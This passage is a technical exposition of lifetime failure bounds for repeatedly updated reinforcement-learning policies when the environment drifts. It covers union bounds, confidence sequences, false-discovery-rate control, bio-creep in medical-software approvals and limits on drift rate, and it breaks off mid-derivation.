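# Lifetime failure bounds for repeatedly updated policies in a changing environment

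## What a lifetime failure bound is and where it assumes a fixed environment

A lifetime failure bound is an upper limit on the probability that a learning system ever deploys an unsafe policy, counted over all the updates it makes while in use. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses actions from what it observes. Software that recommends products, steers a robot or doses a drug can replace its policy many times as data come in, and any new policy may be worse than the one before. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards or costs that follow its actions, have built statistical tests that keep this risk below a level the operator chooses. Tomashevskiy (2026) points out in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* that most such methods assume the environment never changes.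 Metabolisms, customers and motors do change, and a bound that ignores this can fail even if every calculation behind it is correct.

### The update loop

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) uses a detailed metabolic simulator to study a controller that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. Each day is one episode, a complete run of the policy that yields one outcome. The harm to avoid is hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, and each day receives a cost, here from 0 to 1, based on how much of it occurred. The initial policy is the doctor's prescription.

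The system then repeats a loop, which *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) divides into five steps. It starts from a policy that is believed to be safe. It searches the logged data for a candidate, a new dosing rule that looks like an improvement. It then runs a safety test, which checks statistically whether the data show with enough confidence that the candidate is acceptable. If the candidate passes, it replaces the running policy; if it fails, the old policy stays. Either way, the system goes on collecting data for the next search. A passed test supports a certificate that a particular policy meets a given cost limit, with a given confidence, over a given period. Most of the trouble with drift comes from leaving out the period, which is easy to do.

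The search and the test must use different data. If a search covers just two dosing rules and both are tested on the same log, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing if unsafe, the chance that at least one unsafe rule passes can reach 10%. A real search covers thousands of rules, so the risk can be much higher. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a fifth of the episodes to search for a single candidate and the rest to test it.

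*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) still follows this template. It splits the data, computes a one-sided confidence bound on the candidate's gain over a baseline, and keeps the baseline if the bound is too low. The template also worked in the insulin simulations. Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials in which a conventional learning algorithm often proposed doses that increased hypoglycemia, even though its objective penalised hypoglycemia. Their version with the test never did, and three to six months of data were enough for it to improve on the initial prescription.

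### Two different probabilities

There are two kinds of chance in the statement "this policy is safe with 95% confidence", and people mix them up.

One source of variation is chance within the environment. Meals, exercise and illness vary, so the same dosing rule can work well one day and badly the next. Write $J_t(\pi)$ for the expected cost of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$, averaged over all the ways that day might go. The policy is safe in episode $t$ if $J_t(\pi)$ is at most the limit $c$, that is, if $J_t(\pi)\le c$. If a day costs 1 when hypoglycemia occurs and 0 otherwise, a limit of $c=0.20$ allows up to a 20% chance of hypoglycemia each day, so a policy that counts as safe every day can still cause harm on some of them.

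The other is chance in the data. The operator can't observe $J_t(\pi)$ and has only a finite log, which may by chance make a dangerous rule look harmless. The confidence level limits how often this happens. With $\delta=0.05$, if the whole procedure were repeated with fresh logs, an unsafe candidate would pass at most one time in twenty. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, therefore treat safety as a property of the algorithm that releases policies. Their algorithm releases a policy only if a high-confidence upper bound on its expected cumulative cost is below the threshold. Theocharous and colleagues say that calling a policy safe expresses a belief justified by the data, and that the policy may still be unsafe.

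Thomas and colleagues write both layers into one line:

$$\Pr\big(\mathbf{E}_{D'}[\hat g(a(D),D')]\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $D$ is the log, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm $a$ returns from it, and $\hat g$ measures how far the policy exceeds the limit. The inner expectation is over new data $D'$ (chance in the environment), and the outer probability is over the log $D$ (chance in the data). They also state that $D$ and $D'$ are independent and identically distributed, which assumes a fixed environment.

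### From one test to a lifetime

For a single test there is a simple bound. Suppose the log gives $n$ independent costs between 0 and 1, all with mean $J(\pi)$, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be their average. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta_k$,

$$J(\pi)\le \hat J(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_k)}{2n}} .$$

The candidate in update $k$ passes if the right-hand side is at most $c$. With 1,000 episodes and $\delta_k=0.05$, the half-width (the term added to the observed average) is 0.039. If $c=0.20$, a candidate with an observed average of 0.16 therefore passes, while one with an average of 0.17 does not.

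Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the cost distribution, so tests based on it need more data. In a regression example from Thomas and colleagues, such a test needed around 500,000 data points to approve a solution more than half the time. A version using Student's t-test needed around 1,500, but its stated confidence is only approximate.

Now repeat the loop. A 5% risk per update is not a 5% risk per lifetime. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, puts the probability that at least one of several errors occurs at no more than the sum of their probabilities:

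$$\Pr(\text{some unsafe policy ever passes})\le \delta_1+\delta_2+\dots+\delta_K .$$

If each of twenty tests has an error probability of at most 5%, adding these limits gives a lifetime bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. The actual risk can also be high. If all twenty candidates were unsafe and each test erred independently with probability 5%, the chance of at least one error would be $1-0.95^{20}$, about 64%. Theocharous and colleagues state this limitation for their algorithm, Daedalus, whose guarantee of $\delta$ per update becomes $\min\{1,k\delta\}$ over $k$ updates.

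The remedy is to fix the lifetime total first, as an error budget $\delta$, and to give each test a share $\delta_k$. Twenty tests at 0.25% each add up to 5%. The sum holds whether or not the errors are independent, which matters because successive candidates come from overlapping data. (If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the shares must shrink along a schedule; such schedules belong with the restarting of tests.)

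Reducing the share from 5% to 0.25% widens the half-width by a factor of $\sqrt2$, from 0.039 to 0.055 at 1,000 episodes, because $\ln 400$ is exactly twice $\ln 20$. The operator needs 2,000 episodes to restore the original precision. For a controller that produces one episode a day, that takes about five and a half years instead of just under three. A stricter lifetime guarantee therefore pushes the test towards older data, for which a fixed environment is least plausible.

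### Tools for logged and continuously watched data

The candidate has never run, so its cost must be estimated from days on which another policy chose the doses. This is called off-policy evaluation, and the standard tool is importance sampling, which weights each logged day by how much more likely the candidate was than the running policy to take the logged actions. If the running policy gave a certain dose with probability 0.2 and the candidate would have given it with probability 0.4, the ratio is 2. A day's weight is the product of the ratios for all its doses. The average of weight times cost is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected cost, provided the running policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take. Three doses with a ratio of 2 give a weight of 8. The reweighted costs then range from 0 to 8, and Hoeffding's half-width grows eightfold, so the same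 precision takes 64 times as many days. Importance sampling corrects only for the change of policy, not for changes in the environment, so a day from last March yields an estimate of what the candidate would have cost last March.

Operators rarely wait for a sample size fixed in advance. They look at the results, and if those are inconclusive they collect more and look again. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that tolerates this. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain it through betting: a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against a null hypothesis, at odds under which nobody can expect to profit if the hypothesis is true. The formal requirement is that the expected value of the process under the null is at most 1 at every stopping time, meaning any rule for when to stop that uses only the data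 so far. For the dosing controller the null is that the candidate's expected cost is at least $c=0.20$ in every episode, and one fair bet multiplies the money each day by $1+(0.20-\text{cost})$. A day without cost multiplies it by 1.2 and a day of cost 1 cuts it to a fifth. Ville's inequality then gives

$$\Pr(\text{the e-process ever reaches } 1/\alpha)\le \alpha$$

under the null, so the operator may certify the candidate the first time the money reaches 20 and be wrong at most 5% of the time, however often anyone looked. If each day costs exactly 0.10, that takes 32 days. But look at what the 20 units refute. They are evidence against a cost of at least 0.20 on every day so far. In a fixed environment that is the same as evidence that the cost is below 0.20 now. In a changing one the gambler may have won all the money in the spring.

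Confidence sequences are used for estimation, as e-processes are for testing. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with probability 95% at one sample size, chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and with probability 95% all of them contain the true value. It can be built by running an e-process against every possible value and keeping, at each moment, the values whose e-process is still below 20. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, gives the example of someone who uses a friend's game records to find out whether his own strategy is better. The intervals for the two strategies overlap, so he collects more games and checks again, but the ordinary intervals' guarantee no longer holds when he does this. In Bongers's simulation, the ordinary interval missed the true value at several sample sizes, while the confidence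 sequence's probability of ever missing it stayed within the stated error rate.

With either tool, $\delta$ must still be divided among the candidates. An e-process allows repeated checks of one candidate, but twenty candidates with an e-process each still need twenty shares of $\delta$.

### Where the fixed environment comes in

The loop relies on an unchanging environment in three separate places. A repair to one leaves the others as they were.

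Pooled old data stand for the present. Let the limit be $c=0.20$ and the log hold 1,000 days. On the first 900 the candidate's expected cost was 0.10. Then the patient became more sensitive to insulin, and on the last 100 days it is 0.30. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the reweighted costs still lie between 0 and 1. The pooled average has the expected value

$$0.9\times 0.10+0.1\times 0.30=0.12 ,$$

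the half-width at 5% is 0.039, and the upper bound comes out near 0.159, comfortably inside the limit. The test passes whenever the observed average is at most 0.161, and Hoeffding's inequality, applied now to the average itself, puts the probability of that above 96%. A test with a nominal error of 5% lets through a policy that is unsafe today at least 96 times in 100.

The calculation is correct. Hoeffding's inequality needs independent, bounded costs, and it holds even when their means differ. It then bounds the average of those means over the three-year log, which is 0.12, but the operator wanted $J_t(\pi)$ for today. Using a smaller share of the budget barely helps. At 0.25%, the upper bound is about 0.175 and the unsafe candidate still passes at least 72% of the time. Waiting helps, but if the cost stays at 0.30 and the operator keeps pooling everything, the upper bound takes about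 450 unsafe days to exceed 0.20.

A policy's performance can change over time in real logs. Theocharous and colleagues took about 300,000 episodes, spanning several days, from the website of a large hotel and entertainment company and used importance sampling to estimate how a new promotion policy would have performed over that period. The estimated click rate began at 0.10, fell to nearly zero around the middle and later climbed back. A t-test comparing the first 100,000 episodes with the next 60,000 gave a p-value of $1.6\times10^{-33}$, so sampling noise does not plausibly explain the difference. While the rate is falling, a running average stays above the current value. Chandak and colleagues found in simulation that a safety test that ignored drift failed far more often than its 5% target.

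The certificate assumes that the policy's expected cost today will hold throughout deployment. Suppose the test used only fresh data and got today's expected cost exactly right, at 0.15, and the policy will run for months. If its expected cost rises by 0.001 a day, it will cross the limit of 0.20 after 50 days, even though the certificate was true when issued. Better estimates of present cost cannot fix this, because the missing information is about the future.

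Daedalus keeps a permanent list of every policy it has deemed safe and always runs the one it expects to do best. The initial policy is on the list from the start without a test. This is sensible in a fixed environment, where a safe policy stays safe. If the environment drifts, a policy that passed two years ago may be dangerous when the system returns to it, and so may the doctor's original prescription. Drift also invalidates the union bound, which adds up the tests' error probabilities, $\delta_1+\dots+\delta_K$, and assumes that a policy can be unsafe only if a test wrongly passed it. Under drift, a policy can become unsafe between tests even if every test was correct, and the sum does not account for this change.

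### Kinds of drift

Here, drift means any change over time in users, dynamics or costs that changes a policy's expected cost, $J_t(\pi)$. A change that leaves $J_t(\pi)$ the same for every policy under consideration does not invalidate the bound, even if it is obvious in the raw data.

Drift can be gradual, abrupt or seasonal. Chandak and colleagues give increasing friction in a robot's motors and the fading of its battery as examples of gradual drift, and physical damage or a sensor upgrade as examples of abrupt drift. Their simulated shop has seasonal drift, because a user's interest in each product rises and falls in a cycle. Theocharous and colleagues add that news coverage can shift public opinion of a product in one jump, and that some environments both jump and drift smoothly. The type of drift determines which remedies could work. Someone who knows that the cost changes slowly can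 allow for the change, and a regular seasonal pattern can be forecast, but today's log contains no sign of a jump that will happen tomorrow.

Drift can also be sorted by what changes. The users may change, as when a clinic that treated mostly adults begins to see teenagers, whose bodies and habits are different. The dynamics may change, so that the same action in the same situation has different consequences, as when a patient's insulin sensitivity shifts. Or the costs may change while behaviour stays the same, as when a doctor starts to count a previously acceptable blood-sugar level as harmful. Only a change in costs can leave the old log fully usable, and only if the log contains the blood-sugar readings themselves, because one can then recompute each day's cost under the new definition.

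Finally, Tomashevskiy classifies non-stationarity by its cause. It is passive when it comes from outside the learning system, active when the system causes it, and hybrid when both contribute. Seasons and ageing hardware are passive causes. Recommendation fatigue, which Theocharous and colleagues list among the practical problems of their field, is active. People who see too many offers stop paying attention to any of them. Active non-stationarity is the hardest to handle, because $J_t(\pi)$ then depends on which policies ran before episode $t$ as well as on the date. Last year's log records the responses of users whom last year's policy had shaped. If a candidate policy sends twice as many offers, after a few months its users will respond in ways that the log doesn't contain. Chandak and colleagues assume that neither active non-stationarity nor jumps occur.

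## Deciding what the guarantee should promise when conditions change

When the environment drifts, the same policy can be safe in March and unsafe in June, so the operator has to specify which days count toward a lifetime failure bound. The possible guarantees differ in which failures they allow and in how much the operator must assume about the drift. A limit on average cost needs the weakest assumption, but it can be met despite a long stretch of failures.

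### Safe on the day, or safe for as long as it runs

Suppose update $k$ puts policy $\pi_k$ into service in episode $t_k$. The narrowest promise covers only that episode:

$$\Pr\big(J_{t_k}(\pi_k)>c \text{ for some } k\big)\le\delta .$$

A guarantee that each policy is safe when deployed doesn't cover what happens afterward. A dosing rule that starts out safe and exceeds the limit 50 days later doesn't violate it. Keeping the old policy after a candidate fails its test doesn't count as a deployment, so a system whose candidates keep failing can run an unsafe policy for years without violating the guarantee. A stricter test makes this more likely. The guarantee is reasonable for a recommender that retrains every night, because conditions have little time to change between updates, but it is a poor fit for a controller that runs the same policy for months.

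For such a controller the promise has to cover every episode in which a policy runs, with the initial policy included as $\pi_0$:

$$\Pr\big(J_t(\pi_k)>c \text{ for some } k \text{ and some } t \text{ with } t_k\le t<t_{k+1}\big)\le\delta .$$

A patient would presumably want this guarantee, but data alone can't support it. Suppose two environments are identical up to today, but tomorrow the candidate's expected cost stays at 0.10 in one and jumps to 0.50 in the other. Because the logs are the same, the test deploys the candidate with the same probability $p$ in both, and every deployment in the second environment breaks the guarantee. Keeping the failure probability within $\delta=0.05$ therefore requires $p$ to be at most 0.05, so the test rejects a good candidate in the first environment at least 95% of the time. To do better, the operator needs a limit on how much the environment can change,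 and that limit has to come from outside the data.

The deployment-day guarantee also needs such a limit, since the log always ends before deployment. For that guarantee, the assumption only has to cover the time between the logged episodes and the next one, while a guarantee for the whole running time needs it to hold for as long as the policy will run.

### Keeping the average within the limit

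A much weaker promise concerns the average over the system's life so far:

$$\Pr\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}J_t(\text{policy running in episode }t)\le c\ \text{ for every } T\Big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The average describes episodes that have already happened, for which the operator has measurements. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, derive confidence sequences for such averages that allow the expected value to change in any way between episodes. In their contextual bandit setting, each episode is a single decision. For example, a patient arrives, the policy picks a treatment, and a reward between 0 and 1 follows. Their results also apply to costs if cost is defined as one minus reward.

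The idea is simple. Let $X_i$ be the observed cost in episode $i$ and $J_i$ its expected value given everything that happened before. The difference $X_i-J_i$ has expected value zero whatever $J_i$ happens to be, so the sum of these differences wanders around zero without a trend, even if the $J_i$ themselves jump about. How far it wanders depends on

$$V_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(X_i-\bar X_{i-1}\big)^2 ,$$

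the accumulated squared distance between each cost and the average of the earlier ones. One of their two sequences then gives, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and for all $t$ at once,

$$\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}J_i\ \le\ \frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}X_i+\frac{\sqrt{2.13\,\ell_t V_t}}{t}+\text{smaller terms},\qquad \ell_t=2\ln(1+\ln V_t)+\ln\frac{1.65}{\alpha},$$

for $V_t$ of at least 1. This sequence narrows at the best possible rate as $t$ grows. Their other one, which has no closed formula, was much narrower in their simulations.

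The bound remains valid under drift because it depends on the $J_i$ only through their sum. An e-process for a fixed value instead multiplies factors that each depend on one episode's $J_i$, and the average of the $J_i$ does not determine that product. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show the consequence in a simulation with an abrupt change at episode 1,000. The intervals built for a fixed value were tight before the change but missed the true average after it, while the new intervals still covered it.

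The same method can estimate the average cost of a candidate that never ran, with importance sampling supplying the $X_i$. For this use, the environment may change in any way that doesn't depend on the actions taken or the rewards received. Active non-stationarity, such as recommendation fatigue, violates this condition. The intervals then still cover a well-defined quantity, but it describes how the candidate would do with users whom another policy has shaped. For policies that did run, the importance weights are all 1 and the average describes what the system actually did, so this problem doesn't arise.

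A bound on the past becomes a promise about the future in one more step. A cost never exceeds 1, so one further episode adds at most 1 to the total. If $U_t$ is the upper confidence bound on the average so far, the system can run any policy at all in the next episode provided that

$$tU_t+1\le (t+1)c .$$

Otherwise it runs a fallback policy, one whose expected cost stays at or below $c$. The average then remains within the limit at every $T$ with the stated confidence, however the environment treats the other policies. (The condition on the fallback is itself an assumption about drift, though it concerns one policy only. Learning-to-approve schemes, which belong with the choice of what runs while no policy is certified, also bound an average risk.)

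The trouble lies in what an average forgives. Take a limit of 5%. A system fails in 1% of its first 900 episodes and then, after a change, in 21% of the next 100. The average is

$$0.9\times1\%+0.1\times21\%=3\% ,$$

comfortably inside the limit, although about 21 of the 30 expected failures fall in the last tenth of the record. It could go on like this for 225 bad episodes in all before the average reached 5%. In general, $N$ episodes at a low cost $a$ pay for $N(c-a)/(b-c)$ episodes at a high cost $b$, so a system with a good record ten times as long may fail for ten times as long. More data would only confirm the verdict. With the same pattern stretched over 10,000 episodes, $V_t$ is about 290, the leading term of the half-width is about 0.7 percentage points, and the upper bound stays below 5% with the smaller terms included. The confidence sequence has correctly certified an average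 that contains 1,000 episodes at more than four times the limit.

An average suits losses that add up and fall on one party, such as energy use or wasted advertising. In a clinic it is a poor fit, because the patient in episode 950 gains nothing from the good results of the patient in episode 50. The cumulative constraint violation, which comes up again in the discussion of restarting tests, adds up only the excesses over the limit, so good episodes can't offset bad ones.

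*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses these intervals to find the best of $m$ policies. Each policy gets an error share of $\alpha/m$, and the procedure drops a policy once its upper bound on reward falls below another policy's lower bound. Applied to an experiment with 15,292 social-media users in Kenya and Nigeria, the procedure dropped a video-training policy after about 1,000 users. Molitor assumes that policy values do not change, mentions novelty and fatigue as reasons why they might, and leaves that case to future work. If the values drifted, the intervals would still cover each policy's average to date. But the procedure would drop policies for having done worse on average so far, and a dropped policy might be the best one today.

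### Counting bad deployments, and the problem of bio-creep

An operator who expects thousands of updates may accept a few unsafe deployments and want to limit only their number. If $B$ is that number, the guarantee is $\mathbf{E}[B]\le b$. The probability of at least one unsafe deployment never exceeds the expected number, so $b=0.05$ implies a 5% lifetime failure bound on deployments, while $b=2$ allows an average of two unsafe deployments. This bound doesn't account for how bad each deployment was or how long it lasted, so it suits software that the operator can roll back quickly and easily.

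Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study such counts for diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers agree on a protocol in advance and then release updates without further review, but had not specified what the protocol should require. Feng and her co-authors judge a model by its sensitivity (the share of sick people it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), comparing it with a reference model instead of a fixed limit $c$. An update is acceptable if it is at most a margin $\epsilon$ worse than the reference model on each measure and better on at least one.

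Suppose the reference is always the latest approved model and $\epsilon=0.05$. An update that loses 0.025 of sensitivity and gains 0.0125 of specificity is acceptable. So is a following update that does the reverse. After the pair, both measures are 0.0125 lower than at the start, no test has made an error, and the next pair starts from the lower level. In terms of cost, a rule that demands only $J(\pi_k)\le J(\pi_{k-1})+\epsilon$ allows

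$$J(\pi_K)=J(\pi_0)+K\epsilon .$$

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It arises in a series of non-inferiority trials, where each new drug can be slightly worse than the one before it.

To catch it, Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with *any* model approved earlier. The Bad Approval Count is the expected number of bad approvals within the last $W$ time points. To keep this count below $\alpha$, their procedure tests each candidate against the earlier approved models, from oldest to latest, and stops at the first failure. Because the order is fixed, every comparison can use the candidate's full error share. The shares of all candidates tested within the last $W$ time points must add up to at most $\alpha$, and a candidate's share becomes available again when its test is more than $W$ time points old.

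If occasional setbacks are tolerable, a ratio is less strict. A benchmark, in their terms, is an approved model that has also passed a superiority test against the previous benchmark. The two Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios are

$$\frac{\text{bad approvals}}{1+\text{new benchmarks}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\text{bad benchmarks}}{1+\text{new benchmarks}} ,$$

again over the last $W$ time points, where a bad benchmark is one that isn't really superior. The denominator leaves out ordinary approvals because a manufacturer could inflate those by switching back and forth between two models that are acceptable to each other. The procedure controls the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator, which is easier than controlling the expected ratio.

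The simulations compare these two new procedures with simpler rules. The new procedures use $\epsilon=0.05$, $W=15$ and $\alpha=0.2$, and the simpler rules run each test at level 0.05. In one scenario, the manufacturer proposes slowly declining models like those described above, over 200 time points. In another, which has 100 time points, the proposed models improve at first and then alternate between decline and improvement. The table gives averages over 50 runs of each scenario, and the approvals include the starting model. "Bad" is the highest Bad Approval Count at any time.

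| Reference for comparison | Slow decline: approved | Final sensitivity | Bad | Ups and downs: approved | Final sensitivity | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never update) | 1.0 | 0.788 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.697 | 0 |
| Latest approved model | 9.9 | 0.715 | 1.18 | 3.7 | 0.801 | 0.02 |
| First model only | 2.2 | 0.779 | 0.06 | 43.4 | 0.749 | 6.30 |
| All approved models, count controlled | 2.0 | 0.778 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.799 | 0 |
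| All approved models, ratios controlled | 1.9 | 0.777 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.799 | 0 |

Comparing with the latest model lost about seven points of sensitivity in the slow-decline scenario. Comparing with the first model prevented that loss, but in the other scenario it approved dozens of models, many of them worse than ones already in use. A fixed cost limit has the same weakness as a fixed first model, because it stops the decline at $c$ but lets the cost vary freely below that. The stricter procedures did well in both scenarios but were slower when real improvements came fast. In a scenario where every proposal was four points better than the current model, average specificity over the run was 0.753 with the count controlled and 0.770 with comparison to the latest model only.

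All of these guarantees assume a constant patient population. Feng and colleagues also tested candidate models that were worse than the current model on average and whose quality rose and fell in a cycle. When all models rose and fell together, their ranking did not change, and the Bad Approval Count remained at 0.02, as it had without any trend. When the cycles were out of step, bad candidates sometimes looked superior, the procedure approved some of them, and average specificity fell to 0.687, compared with 0.711 for never updating. Errors are hard to define in that case, because an approval that looks bad next month may look excellent the month after. The recommendation is to check that the rankings are reasonably stable before using either procedure.

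However, a stable ranking preserves only a relative guarantee. If drift raises the running policy's cost from 0.10 to 0.25, a candidate with a cost of 0.24 is an improvement, but an operator with a limit of 0.20 should deploy neither.

### Letting old mistakes count for less

The count over the last $W$ time points already forgets: ten successive periods, each with an expected count of 0.2, can add up to two bad approvals. Some methods make the forgetting gradual. They start from the false discovery rate, which for safety tests is the expected share of unsafe policies among all those deployed. Write $R_t=1$ if test $t$ leads to a deployment and 0 otherwise, and $B_t=1$ if that deployment is also unsafe. Then

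$$\mathrm{FDR}(T)=\mathbf{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{t\le T}B_t}{\max\{1,\sum_{t\le T}R_t\}}\right].$$

A rate of 5% over 1,000 deployments allows about 50 unsafe ones, so this promise is of no use where a single failure is a disaster.

Methods that control the rate keep a budget called alpha-wealth. Each test uses some of it, and each deployment adds some back, because more deployments allow more errors at the same rate. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, describe two ways this goes wrong over long periods. In *piggybacking*, a run of successes builds up so much alpha-wealth that later tests become lenient. If good candidates then become scarce, a burst of bad deployments gets through, even though the rate over the whole history stays within its limit. *Alpha-death* occurs when a run of failures uses up the alpha-wealth, leaving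 the thresholds so close to zero that hardly any candidate can pass again, however good it is.

Their answer is the decaying-memory false discovery rate, which discounts both sums by a factor $\lambda$ per test:

$$\text{mem-FDR}(T)=\mathbf{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{t\le T}\lambda^{T-t}B_t}{\max\{1,\sum_{t\le T}\lambda^{T-t}R_t\}}\right],\qquad 0<\lambda\le1 .$$

With $\lambda=0.99$, a bad deployment 100 tests ago has a weight of 0.37, and one 500 tests ago has a weight of less than 0.01. Ramdas and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests in which most null hypotheses were false, followed by 1,000 in which most were true, which corresponds to a good period for candidates and then a bad one. The ordinary method's discounted error rate rose sharply after the switch. The version with decaying memory smoothed out most of that spike but made fewer real discoveries in the second half.

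To deal with alpha-death, they propose pausing the tests, letting the discounted sums fade, and starting again with a full account. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, object that no anomaly can be detected during the pause, and that nobody has shown that the error rate stays under control after the reset. Rebjock and colleagues instead give every test a minimum threshold of $\alpha\eta(1-\lambda)$, where $\eta$ is a constant they add to the denominator instead of taking its maximum with 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.99$, the minimum is 0.001. In simulations with 100 data sets of 20,000 points for each frequency of anomalies, the ordinary methods found almost nothing once anomalies became rare. The new versions still detected a substantial fraction of them, but the share of false alarms over the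 whole history rose.

That trade is sensible for someone watching servers, but for safety tests it gives up the lifetime bound. If each unsafe candidate always has a 0.001 chance of passing, the chance that at least one has passed after 1,000 independent tests of such candidates is $1-0.999^{1000}$, about 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. The basic guarantees also assume independent tests, which the union bound does not, and overlapping logs violate that assumption. Rebjock and colleagues have a version for tests that depend only on the last $L$ results. It delays each addition to the error allowance by $L$ tests and controls a ratio of expected values.

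Fisher (2021), in *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"*, suggests dropping old tests and computing the false discovery rate over recent ones. The error shares then need to add up to 1 only among the recent tests, so old shares can be reused. Fisher warns that this rate is harder to control at an adaptive stopping time, meaning one that depends on the results. As a crude example, suppose each quarter has an independent 5% chance that all its deployments are bad, and otherwise none are. On any date fixed in advance, the expected share of bad deployments in the latest quarter is 5%. But an operator who waits for a wave of complaints before checking will find a share of 100%, and such a wave is about 95% likely within 59 quarters. A lifetime error budget doesn't renew itself, so waiting can't exhaust it in this way. Since audits tend to follow trouble, a guarantee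 about recent errors should come with audit dates fixed in advance.

Discounting past errors changes which mistakes count toward the guarantee, while discounting past data changes the estimate of $J_t(\pi)$ used in each test. Both can use a factor such as 0.99, but the first applies it per test and the second per episode. An operator can discount errors and still pool three years of data in every test. Such a test can pass an unsafe candidate almost every time, and no method of counting errors fixes this, because all of them assume that each test's error rate stays within its stated level. An operator can also give old data less weight, or ignore it, while still counting every past test in the error budget. A lifetime failure bound under drift needs this second combination, because an unsafe deployment from two years ago still counts against the bound even when the data from that time is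 no longer evidence about current conditions.

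## Setting a limit on how fast the environment may change

A guarantee about future episodes requires a limit on drift, and that limit can't be inferred from the data alone, because two environments can produce the same log and still differ in later episodes. Chandak and colleagues point out that without such a limit, a policy's future performance can lie anywhere between the best and worst possible outcomes, however much data the operator collects.

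The simplest limit is on the size of each change. Let $v$ be the largest change in any policy's expected cost from one episode to the next. Then

$$J_{t+h}(\pi)\le J_t(\pi)+vh .$$

No method can do better with this assumption alone. The limit allows the cost to rise by exactly $v$ per episode from tomorrow on, and such a rise would leave the existing log unchanged. So even an operator who knew today's cost exactly could not safely certify a candidate with $J_t(\pi)>c-vh$.

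A guarantee that cost stays below a fixed limit $c$ requires a limit only on how fast costs can rise. A guarantee that the candidate will do better than the current policy also requires a limit on how fast costs can fall. The candidate's cost may rise while the current policy's cost falls, so the gap between them can shrink by up to $2v$ per episode.

The certificate should include this assumption by stating that if no policy's expected cost rises by more than $v$ per episode, from the oldest episode in the test data to episode $t+h$, then this policy's expected cost stays within $c$ until episode $t+h$, with confidence $1-\delta_k$. The error budget covers unrepresentative test data but not a wrong value of $v$. If the operator thinks drift has a probability $q$ of exceeding $v$ at some point, the lifetime failure probability can be as high as $\delta+q$. For example, if $\delta=0.05$ and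 $q=0.10$, it can be as high as 15%.

### What the usual limits rule out

The table gives five common limits. All but the one on dynamics and rewards are written here in terms of expected cost.

| Limit | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in dynamics and rewards | In every state and for every action, transition probabilities change by at most $\varepsilon_P$ in total, and the mean reward by at most $\varepsilon_R$, per episode | A large change in even one rarely visited state |
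| Smooth cost | $\lvert J_{t+1}(\pi)-J_t(\pi)\rvert\le v$ | Any jump larger than $v$ |
| Bounded discrepancy | $\lvert J_t(\pi)-\frac1w\sum_{i=1}^{w}J_{t-i}(\pi)\rvert\le V$ for $w=1,\dots,W$ | Jumps larger than $V$, and some runs of smaller ones in the same direction |
| Total variation budget | $\sum_t\lvert J_{t+1}(\pi)-J_t(\pi)\rvert\le B$ | Steady drift that never ends |
| Few jumps | $J_t(\pi)$ is constant except at $S$ moments | All gradual drift |

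*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) introduced the bounded discrepancy to limit the error of medical prediction models instead of the cost of policies. It compares each new period, such as a month, with the average of the last $w$ periods, for every $w$ up to $W$. The operator has to know both $V$ and $W$. If the cost rises steadily by $v$ per period, the current cost differs from the average over the last $W$ periods by $v(W+1)/2$, so $V$ must be at least that large. Unlike a small $v$, a large $V$ allows an occasional jump.

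A total variation budget is looser still. In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, Ding and Lavaei (2023) let dynamics, rewards and safety constraints change in any pattern, as long as the total change stays within a known budget. This is of little use for certifying a policy on a particular day, because all the remaining change could happen the next day. With 0.3 left in the budget, a candidate at 0.10 could be at 0.40 in the next episode. Ding and Lavaei therefore guarantee safety only over the long run, where good episodes can offset bad ones, and say that a policy may violate the constraint in some episodes. They assume that the budget, or an upper bound on it, is available "via an oracle", which leaves open how an operator would obtain it.

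Long constant stretches separated by a few jumps are a special case of such a budget. Within a stretch, old data are as good as new, which makes testing easy. But an operator can't tell from the number of jumps when the next one will come. Even if the operator assumes that a jump has a probability of at most 0.001 per day, independently of the past, the chance of a jump within 50 days can be as high as 4.9%. If any jump could make the policy unsafe, this chance takes up almost all of a 5% error budget.

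### Small changes in dynamics, large changes in cost

Limiting the dynamics looks like the natural choice, since engineers often know how fast a motor wears or a battery fades. Chandak and colleagues worked out what such a limit implies for performance. In their setting each step brings a reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and a discount factor $\gamma<1$ gives the reward $k$ steps into the episode a weight of $\gamma^k$. The expected return of policy $\pi$ in episode $i$ is then

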